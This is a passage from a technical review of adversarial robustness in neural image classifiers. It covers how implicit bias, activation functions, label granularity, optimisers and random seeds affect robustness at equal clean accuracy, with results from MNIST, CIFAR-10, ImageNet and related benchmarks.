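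A network with one hidden unit per training point can classify such data robustly. If no inner product between two different training points exceeds cd in absolute value, where c is below 1, this network withstands every change of size up to (1 − c)/4 times √d. Since no two points are more than 2√d apart, no network could do better by more than a constant factor. At any stationary point of the weight-space problem, however, a change of size at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the label of every training point. When m is about as large as d, this change does not grow with d, even though the inputs have length √d.

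The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which make the weights into each hidden unit a weighted sum of training points. In a unit that raises the score, + points have nonnegative coefficients and − points have nonpositive ones. In a unit that lowers the score, the signs are reversed. Because the training points are nearly at right angles, subtracting a small multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training points each multiplied by its label, from a + point never increases the input to a score-raising unit or decreases the input to a score-lowering one.

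A score-lowering unit may start below zero, where a small rise doesn't change its output. Vardi and colleagues therefore bound how far below zero it can be, and divide the change to the input into two parts. The first part brings all these units up to zero, and the second lowers the score by at least 2. This flips the label, because every training point has a score of exactly +1 or −1 at the stationary point. The change can be small because the combined effect of m directions grows in proportion to m, while the length of their sum grows only with √m.

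The direction Σ yᵢxᵢ depends only on the training data, so the same change to an input in this direction fools every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width or starting weights. Adversarial inputs therefore transfer perfectly between these networks. A robust network with equally low loss exists, but retraining from other random seeds would not find it.

In simulations, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with far more points than their proof allows. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single change much shorter than √d flipped the predicted label of every point whose score was within 10% of the lowest, which included at least 92% of the points. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could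 not have predicted those of new points, and the experiment measured robustness only on the training set.

### New inputs from the same clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs. The data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. Each input is a centre plus normally distributed noise, which can be about as long as the centre. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters. The training set needs roughly k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster, and can be much larger than d.

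With high probability over the training set, the network at every stationary point of the weight-space problem then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But a change of at most a constant times √(d/k) flips that network's label for nearly all of them. A different network with at least k hidden units also classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, and it withstands every change up to √d/8. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant, so it guarantees a difference in robustness only when k is large.

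The change that fools the network is again in the direction of the sum of the signed cluster centres. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the linear classifier that sums these centres. Like that classifier, the network responds to changes in all k cluster directions, even though it isn't linear. The robust network responds only to changes in the direction of the cluster an input belongs to. They also point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and would withstand changes of size proportional to √d.

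These theorems describe where gradient flow goes if it reaches a low loss, and the same implicit bias explains both the high clean accuracy and the fragility. They are also consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks use fragile but predictive features. The sum of the signed centres is such a feature, but a classifier does not need it to fit these data.

### How hidden units come to average

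*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) traces the averaging to the start of training. When a network starts with very small weights, its hidden units first change direction while their weights stay small, then keep that direction while their weights grow and the loss falls. In the first phase, a unit that raises the score turns towards the sum of the + points that activate it minus the sum of the − points that do. With ReLU units, all these points count equally, so the unit turns towards an average of + centres.

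Min and Vidal proved part of this early behaviour for a training set consisting of the centres themselves, and conjectured that a fully trained ReLU network is close to a multiple of the averaging network. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture in a similar setting, with exactly orthogonal centres, small starting weights and fixed output weights. They showed that after a number of ordinary gradient descent steps proportional to one over the step size, each hidden unit's weights are nearly a multiple of the sum of the centres in one class. Clean accuracy is then close to 100%, and accuracy under adversarial changes of order √(d/k) is close to zero.

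This proof shows that training reaches the fragile boundary, but it requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of training examples at least as fast as k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples after 100 steps, so the effect seems to need far fewer of both.

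### Changing the activation function

If the equal weighting of training points causes the averaging, a different activation function should prevent it. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU output of a hidden unit with

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

which they call a polynomial ReLU. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the new output is the ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1. Inputs that point in nearly the same direction as the unit now have much more influence on it. If a unit has a cosine of 0.3 with one centre and 0.1 with another, both pull on it equally when p = 1, but the first pulls nine times as hard when p = 3. The unit therefore tends to turn towards a single centre.

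The higher power also weakens attacks that combine many small changes. Suppose a network has one unit per centre, there are 50 negative clusters, and all centres have length 1. An adversary who moves a positive centre by 0.02 towards each of the 50 negative centres makes a change of length 0.14. With ordinary ReLU units, this lowers the score by 50 × 0.02 = 1, enough to cancel it. With p = 3, it lowers the score by only 50 × 0.02³ = 0.0004. Min and Vidal prove that, when the noise is small enough, such a network with p of at least 2 withstands changes up to about R/√2, the same as the nearest-centre classifier, while the averaging network withstands changes up to about R/√k.

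In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training finds the more robust network when p is at least 3. Their simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported this, as hidden units learned the class averages when p = 1 and the individual centres when p = 3. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal have since proved that gradient flow on clustered data finds robust networks with this activation function.

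Min and Vidal also trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST. The accuracies below are averages over five random starts.

| Power p | Clean accuracy | Each pixel may change by 0.05 | Each pixel may change by 0.1 | Euclidean change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 51.2% | 4.0% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 84.4% | 34.6% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 89.2% | 52.2% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 91.3% | 63.7% | 77.5% |

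Without adversarial training, robust accuracy at the 0.1 limit rises from 4.0% to 63.7%, while clean accuracy varies by only 0.2 points. For each power, the reported spread between random starts was below one point, so the choice of activation function mattered far more than the starting weights. Robust accuracy was measured with attacks rather than proved, so the true robustness may be lower. Adversarial training produced a larger gain, reaching 97.2% at the 0.1 limit in Yang and colleagues' comparison, though with a different network and attack.

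The experiment supports the remedy more strongly than the explanation. In a related experiment, Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, so that each digit could act as a cluster within its class. A higher power again made the networks more robust, but the hidden units didn't learn the individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the networks became more robust because their hidden units kept more distinct patterns within each class. They measured this difference in the hidden units but did not show that it caused the robustness.

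### Finer labels

Li and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU but changed the labels. They labelled each training example with its cluster number and trained a network to predict that number, with a separate group of hidden units for each cluster. To get a + or − label, they subtracted the total predicted probability of the − clusters from that of the + clusters. They prove that gradient descent then aligns each hidden unit with one cluster centre. The resulting classifier withstands input changes of size proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

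Finer labels don't rule out fragile solutions. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the units for each cluster respond to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Adding the cluster's own centre is enough to identify the right cluster, so the network has almost zero loss on the finer labels and almost perfect clean accuracy. But input changes of order √(d/k) still make it misclassify. A robust network also fits the finer labels, and with these labels the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the robust network.

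They also tested the idea on images. On CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, then compared networks trained on the two group labels with networks trained on all ten labels. On MNIST, they did the same with odd and even digits. They measured how often each network assigned an attacked image to the right group. Networks trained on ten labels were more robust on both datasets as the perturbation limit increased.

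To look for averaging, they took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small ReLU network, and trained only the final two layers. With two labels, each covering a group of five classes, the weights pointed about equally towards the average features of all five classes in a group. With ten labels, each set of weights pointed mainly towards one class. This matches the theory. But the earlier training had probably already clustered the features by class, so the experiment doesn't show that networks average the same way when they learn from raw pixels.

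Ten labels are clearly not enough to make a CIFAR-10 network robust, since the ordinary network in Yang and colleagues' comparison was trained on all ten and had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. If averaging causes the fragility, it must happen among smaller groups within each class, such as different views or kinds of aeroplane, and training would need labels for those groups.

### How long the limit takes

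The theorems about gradient flow describe where training ends up, which may be far from where practitioners stop. Smorodinsky and colleagues measure how long training takes to get there in a network small enough to analyse completely. It has two ReLU units and learns to separate the points −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1, and gradient descent approaches it. Each class has only one point, so averaging within a class does not reduce robustness.

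Once each unit responds to only one of the two points, the position of the boundary is

x\* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights into the two units and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps t, so the distance from the best boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. For example, a boundary that is 0.1 away from the best position after 10,000 steps would still be about 0.05 away after 100 million.

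Two runs with different starting weights will therefore usually have different boundaries whenever training stops, even though both are converging to the same one. The random seed thus has a lasting effect on robustness that a theorem about the limit doesn't describe. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove the slow rate only for the two-unit network, but they argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster because part of them could behave the same way. Variants of gradient descent that take larger steps as the loss falls converge much faster in linear classifiers, but it isn't clear whether they keep the same implicit bias in nonlinear ones.

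In the setting Li and colleagues study, hidden units average the clusters early in training, long before the weights approach their final direction, so slow convergence doesn't prevent feature averaging. The size of the starting weights may matter more. Li and colleagues' proof requires small starting weights, and Vardi describes a family of linear networks in which large ones change the implicit bias if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰.

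### Deep networks and real images

The proofs of fragility cover networks with one hidden layer, trained on data whose points or clusters are nearly at right angles to one another. Frei and colleagues also assume few enough clusters that a linear classifier can separate the classes, although they expect the result to hold for many more. The general theorem about short weight vectors applies to some deep networks, but not to those with skip connections, such as the ResNets in most of the image experiments. Vardi wrote in 2022 that researchers did not yet understand the implicit bias of such networks well.

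Images partly resemble the clustered data. After subtracting the average MNIST image, Min and Vidal found that images of the same digit tended to point in similar directions, while images of different digits had small or negative correlations. But averaging ten clusters would shrink the margin only by a factor of about 2.2, because the nearest-centre margin is √(k/2) times the averaging margin, where k is the number of clusters.

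Ordinary networks fall short by more than that. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes wide enough for a margin more than three times the usual perturbation limit, but attacks within that limit defeated the ordinary network on every test image. The comparison is rough because the formula for clusters uses Euclidean distance and the measurements don't. Averaging alone could explain the difference only if each class contained several clusters that the network combines, and no one counted the clusters in any of these experiments.

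## Do the optimiser and the random seed change robustness at equal accuracy?

The theorems on averaging describe gradient descent, but many practitioners train with other optimisers. An optimiser is the rule that turns the derivatives of the loss into changes to the weights. In ordinary image classifiers, changing the optimiser often moves clean accuracy by less than a percentage point but robust accuracy by several points or more. No optimiser is the most robust in every setting. Changing only the random seed has had a much smaller effect on robust accuracy under attack. In one study, however, it had a very large effect on certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the perturbation limit alters the predicted label.

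### Proportional steps and equal steps

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its derivative. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the derivatives from a small batch of examples at each step. Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp also divide each weight's step by the recent typical size of its derivative, so a weight with a small derivative moves about as fast as one with a large derivative. The simplest rule of this kind is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its derivative to choose the direction.

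In the two-point example, gradient descent from zero passes through the weights (4.95, 0.495, 0). Sign descent moves the first two weights equally and passes through (4.55, 4.55, 0), which has the same loss. The gradient descent classifier has the larger margin under the Euclidean and maximum norms, but the sign descent classifier has the larger margin when the adversary's total change to the input is limited.

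*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this contrast to a class of neural networks. If the step size shrinks during training, gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, tends towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length. Adam, without the small constant that normally stabilises its division, tends towards a stationary point of the same problem with length measured by the largest absolute weight. Both results concern margins in weight space, not input space.

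### Seven image collections

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. For each optimiser, they tried many step sizes and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, ignoring robustness. The table gives averages over three runs, and the attacks are bounded in the maximum norm. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-100 and Caltech101 contain photographs in about a hundred classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

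| Images | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy: SGD / Adam / RMSProp | Robust accuracy: SGD / Adam / RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.7% / 99.1% / 98.9% | 31.5% / 8.8% / 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 91.2% / 91.0% / 91.2% | 22.3% / 5.3% / 16.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 90.2% / 90.7% / 90.5% | 21.3% / 13.9% / 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 59.8% / 61.1% / 60.4% | 5.6% / 2.5% / 3.5% |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 96.1% / 96.5% / 96.4% | 49.8% / 47.5% / 46.3% |
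| Caltech101 | 2/255 | 70.8% / 72.3% / 73.8% | 27.9% / 22.0% / 1.9% |
| Imagenette | 2/255 | 89.4% / 89.8% / 89.8% | 14.3% / 6.2% / 6.2% |

SGD has the highest robust accuracy in every row. It also has the lowest clean accuracy in every row except Fashion-MNIST, so a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy might contribute, but most of the differences in clean accuracy are tiny. SGD's advantage can also appear without an adversary. With strong random noise on the Imagenette images, the SGD network got 67.2% right, the Adam network 29.1% and the RMSProp network 28.3%.

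Some of these gaps depend on other training choices. The largest one, on Caltech101, nearly disappeared when Ma and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Robust accuracy was then 13.1% for SGD and 11.3% for RMSProp. On CIFAR-10 the gap remained. Under a Euclidean change of 0.2, robust accuracy was 27.9% for SGD, 16.0% for Adam and 15.2% for RMSProp. Adding momentum to SGD raised robust accuracy on Imagenette from 47.2% to 56.4% at a limit of 1/255, a bigger change than the drop to 39.4% from switching SGD to Adam.

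The result also holds for recordings of spoken commands. Networks trained with the three optimisers had clean accuracies between 84.7% and 85.5%. When the inputs were changed slightly, as measured by Euclidean distance, the SGD network scored 70.0% and the other two about 60%.

### Patterns that training leaves free

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that images contain patterns a classifier doesn't need, and that training does little to control how the classifier responds to them. They expressed each training image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and removed more than half of the patterns, either the weakest or the finest. Networks trained on these reduced images still did well on unaltered test images.

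They then added random noise to the test images in one of ten bands at a time, ranging from coarse patterns to fine ones. Noise in the coarsest band hurt all the networks about equally. In the finer bands, the Adam and RMSProp networks lost much more accuracy than the SGD networks.

The second test is good evidence of where the networks differ. The first is weaker evidence that the fine patterns are irrelevant, because a network can do without a pattern that still helps predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary networks use features that are predictive but fragile, and some of these could lie in the bands that Ma and colleagues removed.

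To see how an optimiser could cause the difference, Ma and colleagues analysed a linear model with three inputs, which can stand for three pixels in a row. Their artificial data never contains the finest wave pattern in three pixels, (1, −2, 1), so the model's weight on that pattern doesn't affect the loss, just as the third weight doesn't in the two-point example.

Gradient descent therefore never changes this free weight, but sign descent can. Suppose the derivative is (3, 1, −1). Its component along the pattern is zero, because 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Its signs are (1, 1, −1), which have a nonzero component because 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so a sign descent step changes the free weight. The free weight stops drifting once the weight on the coarsest pattern begins to oscillate around its best value, but training never reverses the drift that has already occurred.

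In a simulation, the correct weights on the two coarser patterns were 5 and 10, and the free weight started at 0.02. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached almost zero loss. The squared error under the worst Euclidean change was 1.146 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent, which corresponds to a free weight of about 4.3. The sign descent model was therefore only 7% more sensitive to a Euclidean change, far too little to account for the gaps in the table. Real images have many more fine patterns, whose effects could add up, but the analysis doesn't include an estimate of their combined effect.

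### How fast the output can change

For deep networks, Ma and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Computing it exactly is too hard, so they multiplied the constants of the layers to get an upper bound. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. On MNIST, the bounds were 3.80 for SGD, 5.75 for Adam and 6.21 for RMSProp.

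The bound predicts the order of the optimisers' robustness fairly well. Between Adam and RMSProp, the one with the lower bound was more robust on five of the seven datasets. But the bound poorly predicts how much robustness differs. On CIFAR-100, SGD and Adam had similar bounds of 40.4 and 41.9, but their average accuracies over three kinds of perturbation were 55.7% and 45.3%.

One reason may be that the product can be much larger than the true constant. Another is that a low constant protects an input only if the input's score is large enough.

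### Rankings that change with the norm

An earlier study found no such consistent order in ordinary training. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, compared five optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including Adagrad, an older adaptive method. Instead of choosing one perturbation limit, Khoury averaged robust accuracy over a range of limits, giving a score between 0 and 1. These are the scores after ordinary training:

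| Optimiser | MNIST, maximum norm | MNIST, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, maximum norm | CIFAR-10, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum was the most robust optimiser under the maximum norm and the least robust under the Euclidean norm. SGD without momentum was the least robust under the maximum norm. On MNIST, RMSProp was the most robust under the maximum norm and tied for the least robust under the Euclidean norm.

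Khoury nevertheless concluded that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models, because SGD, with or without momentum, came first or tied for first in six of eight comparisons. SGD came first or tied in all four comparisons that used adversarial training. In the four that used ordinary training, SGD and the adaptive methods came first twice each.

The two studies also chose step sizes differently. Khoury chose the step size that gave the most robust model on held-out data, so the comparison shows how robust each optimiser's best model can be but doesn't hold clean accuracy equal. Ma and colleagues chose the step size for accuracy, as most practitioners would, so their experiment better tests whether equally accurate models differ in robustness. They also averaged three runs, whereas Khoury trained one final model for each combination, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the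 table could be due to chance.

Khoury also worked through a linear problem in which the first feature always equals the label and every training example has some features that no other example has. Gradient descent and adaptive methods both fit the training data perfectly. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, shifting every feature by 0.011 is enough to flip the adaptive classifier's label on a new example, compared with about 0.26 for gradient descent. However, the adaptive classifier labels every new example as positive. The two classifiers have equal training loss but very different held-out accuracy, so an accuracy test would tell them apart.

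*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found a result in Adam's favour, using networks with one hidden layer on artificial clusters. Gradient descent produced a linear boundary with a poor margin, while Adam produced a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam's clean accuracy was also higher, so the comparison isn't at equal accuracy, but it shows that equalising the steps can also help a network use more of the data's structure.

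### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces each update with the closest matrix that stretches all directions equally. In theory, training then maximises a margin that depends on how far each layer can stretch its input. In practice, Muon approximates the replacement matrix with a few rounds of a calculation that takes less compute. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of rounds, training can move towards weights that maximise neither this margin nor the Euclidean one. Slowly increasing the number of rounds during training can restore the theoretical behaviour.

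Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared Muon with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, using adversarial training. Many of their models differ too much in clean accuracy to compare here, and AdamW nearly failed to train some networks, but a few pairs are close enough. With a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, SGD reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under the maximum norm, while Muon reached 78.0% and 43.9%.

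The final ImageNet models make a better comparison, because their clean accuracies were 51.0% for SGD and 50.9% for Muon. Muon was slightly more robust under the maximum norm, with 9.3% accuracy under attack compared with 8.4% for SGD. It was less robust under the Euclidean norm (16.8% compared with 23.4%) and against an adversary limited in the total change (3.0% compared with 11.7%). Yan and colleagues tested 2,000 images and hadn't fully tuned Muon at this scale, so the result is weak evidence about which optimiser is better. It does show that two models with nearly the same clean accuracy can rank differently in robustness under different norms.

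### The scale of the starting weights

The starting weights can affect robustness as much as the optimiser does. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied networks that classify the points of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Robustness differed by up to 50% depending on how the starting weights were drawn, and some choices improved it without reducing clean accuracy.

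They also proved an upper limit on how much an attack can change the output. The limit increases with the size of the starting weights, which is consistent with gradient descent never correcting the free weights. But in its basic form the limit doubles with every pass through the training data, for every layer, so after 100 passes it is far too large to be informative about a real network. A network with a larger limit also isn't necessarily more fragile. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

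Ennadir and colleagues changed the rule for drawing the starting weights, whereas changing the random seed only changes which weights the same rule draws and the order of the data.

### Ten seeds and a 29-point spread

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed. They ran a verifier on 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per proof. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within the perturbation limit alters the network's label.

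The ten MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a perturbation limit of 0.007 in the maximum norm, their certified robustness had a mean of 54.3%, a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a range of 83 points. Certified robustness varied less among the Mars networks, with a standard deviation of 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six limits and 11.8 points at the sixth. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

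Le and Cao made the accuracies nearly equal by stopping each run when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. Some runs probably reached the threshold sooner than others, so differences in training time could explain part of the spread in robustness.

The choice of perturbation limit makes the MNIST spread look especially large. Mean certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. The spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to networks whose provable limits differ by roughly 0.001, about a seventh of the 0.007 limit. The spread would shrink at a much lower limit, where nearly every image would pass for every seed, and at a much higher one, where nearly every image would fail.

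### An unproved input may still be robust

When the verifier fails to prove that an image is robust, an adversarial input may exist, or the verifier may have run out of time. Certified robustness is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, while robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Le and Cao count only the images proved robust, so a seed with a low score could have produced a fragile network or one that is hard to verify.

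Results from attacks suggest that the second possibility matters. Ma and colleagues' Adam network had a robust accuracy of 85.4% on MNIST at a limit of 0.05, seven times the limit at which Le and Cao could prove only about half of the images robust. The robust accuracy of Min and Vidal's MNIST networks varied by less than one point between random starts. These networks have different architectures from Le and Cao's, and the studies may scale the pixels differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Attacking the same ten networks would show how much of the 28.9 points is a difference in robustness.

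Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make a network robust or easy to verify. They compared the spread in their results with improvements of up to 9.85 points reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. None of those papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao are right to ask for them. But their spread came from ordinary training, at limits where the curve is steep, so it doesn't show how much the methods in those papers vary.

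The statistical evidence is also weaker for the Mars images. Le and Cao report that the spread significantly exceeds 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.046, but they tested the largest of six standard deviations. The other five were below 6.5 points.

### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether a seed that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was between 96.6% and 98.9%, depending on the limit. The differences between the MNIST networks therefore aren't an accident of which images they happened to face. On the Mars images the correlation ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. (The paper is inconsistent here: its discussion of related work gives 96.3% and 45.5%, and the first of these figures isn't in its table of results.)

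Le and Cao take the low Mars correlations as a warning that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. Chance explains much of the pattern. If ten networks were equally robust overall but failed on different images, testing them on 100 images could still give a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to what Le and Cao found at most of the Mars limits. Each half has only 50 images, which makes the noise larger, and a correlation of 31% between ten pairs of numbers is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Similarly, Jordan found that seeds with higher ordinary accuracy on one test set were, on average, no more accurate on a second.

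### Seeds under adversarial training

When networks are trained against an attack, the spread in robust accuracy between seeds is usually below one point. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that alter only a few pixels. Over three seeds, four training methods had mean robust accuracies between 61.2% and 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used five seeds on CIFAR-10 and found that neither clean nor robust accuracy depended much on the starting weights.

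Attacks also involve random choices, but these add little to the spread. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, ran its standard set of attacks on four models with four random seeds each, and each model's robust accuracy was nearly the same across seeds.

Adversarial training can fail completely with every seed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compared four low-compute forms of adversarial training that use a single attack step. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, all four had robust accuracies above 70% on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations below 0.7 points over three seeds. At 10/255, two of the methods had 0.00% robust accuracy with every seed, while the other two reached 22.5% and 25.9%. Networks that fail this way keep a high clean accuracy, so a clean test set wouldn't reveal the problem.

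Adversarial training penalises a boundary that runs close to the training data, so the starting weights have less influence on where the boundary ends up. This may explain the small spread, but Min and Vidal found a similarly small spread without adversarial training. The attack results therefore fit better with a weakness that every copy acquires from the data and the optimiser than with one that arises by chance.

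Copies with equal robust accuracy can still have different boundaries, since they may fail on different images or in different directions. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights each had their own vulnerable spots. Crawford and colleagues' copies behaved in the same way when the perturbation limit was very small.

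## Do models with equal accuracy diverge when the data source changes?

Copies of a model that differ only in their random seed often diverge in accuracy when the data source changes, by an amount that depends on the change. On many new sources, their accuracies stay within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. On others, copies with the same clean accuracy range from far worse than guessing to clearly better than guessing. Clean accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on a new source when the change is unrelated to the cues a particular model uses. It becomes unreliable when the change affects cues that training left each copy free to use or ignore, and an adversary deliberately looks for such cues.

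### Retraining at fixed clean accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training the same model many times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They check that the copies have nearly the same clean accuracy, then compare them on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. A stress test can use altered images, data from a new source, or a subgroup of the ordinary test data.

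A structural failure would lower every retrained copy's score, so the evidence for underspecification is a spread between the copies' scores. The researchers ask whether this spread is large, whether clean accuracy fails to predict which copies do well, and whether the copies differ systematically. Retraining finds only some of the near-optimal models, so a small spread wouldn't show that they all behave alike.

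They applied the test to 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. The table gives each group's mean accuracy and standard deviation. The alterations are the strongest in a standard set, and ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

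| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. If their scores on pixelated images are normally distributed, the best and worst copies should be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on unaltered images did not help identify the best copy, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of altered image was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the spread was only a few tenths of a point on images with changed brightness and on ObjectNet.

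The larger network had much higher average scores, but its copies still varied, and on images with changed contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did. Two choices besides the random seed may have affected how much its 30 copies varied. All of them started from the same pretrained weights, which may have reduced the variation. The researchers also used three different rules for drawing the remaining starting weights, with ten copies for each, which may have increased it.

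The same researchers studied networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies from different starting weights and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set in how often they ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one. On the four familiar types of camera, two of the copies predicted risks that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. On the new type, the match differed clearly between the two, so a clinic with that camera could get different risk estimates depending on the random seed used in training.

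### Subtracting the noise of the test set

Equally accurate copies can have different scores on a finite test set, because each copy gets different borderline inputs right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows how to subtract this noise. For a test set of n examples, the estimated variance in true accuracy between training runs is

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var(error rate on the test set) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) ]

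Here eᵢ is 1 if a run gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and each variance is over training runs. True accuracy is accuracy over all the data the source could produce. The sum gives the variance that the test-set error rate would have if a run's mistakes on different examples were unrelated. Any variance beyond that means mistakes tend to occur together, so some runs are worse overall. Jordan proves that the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over random test sets is the variance in true accuracy.

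Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The standard deviation was 0.149 points, and it would have been 0.145 if the mistakes were unrelated to one another. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 points for real differences between runs, so almost all of the apparent difference was luck. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

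The correction matters for stress tests because they often have fewer examples than the standard test set, which makes the uncorrected spread larger even if the copies are equally good. For classifiers with two labels, Jordan derives a noise variance of about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. The formula assumes, for example, that among images that 30% of runs label as cats, 30% really are cats. With an error rate of 5% and 1,000 test examples, the measured accuracies of equally accurate copies would still have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

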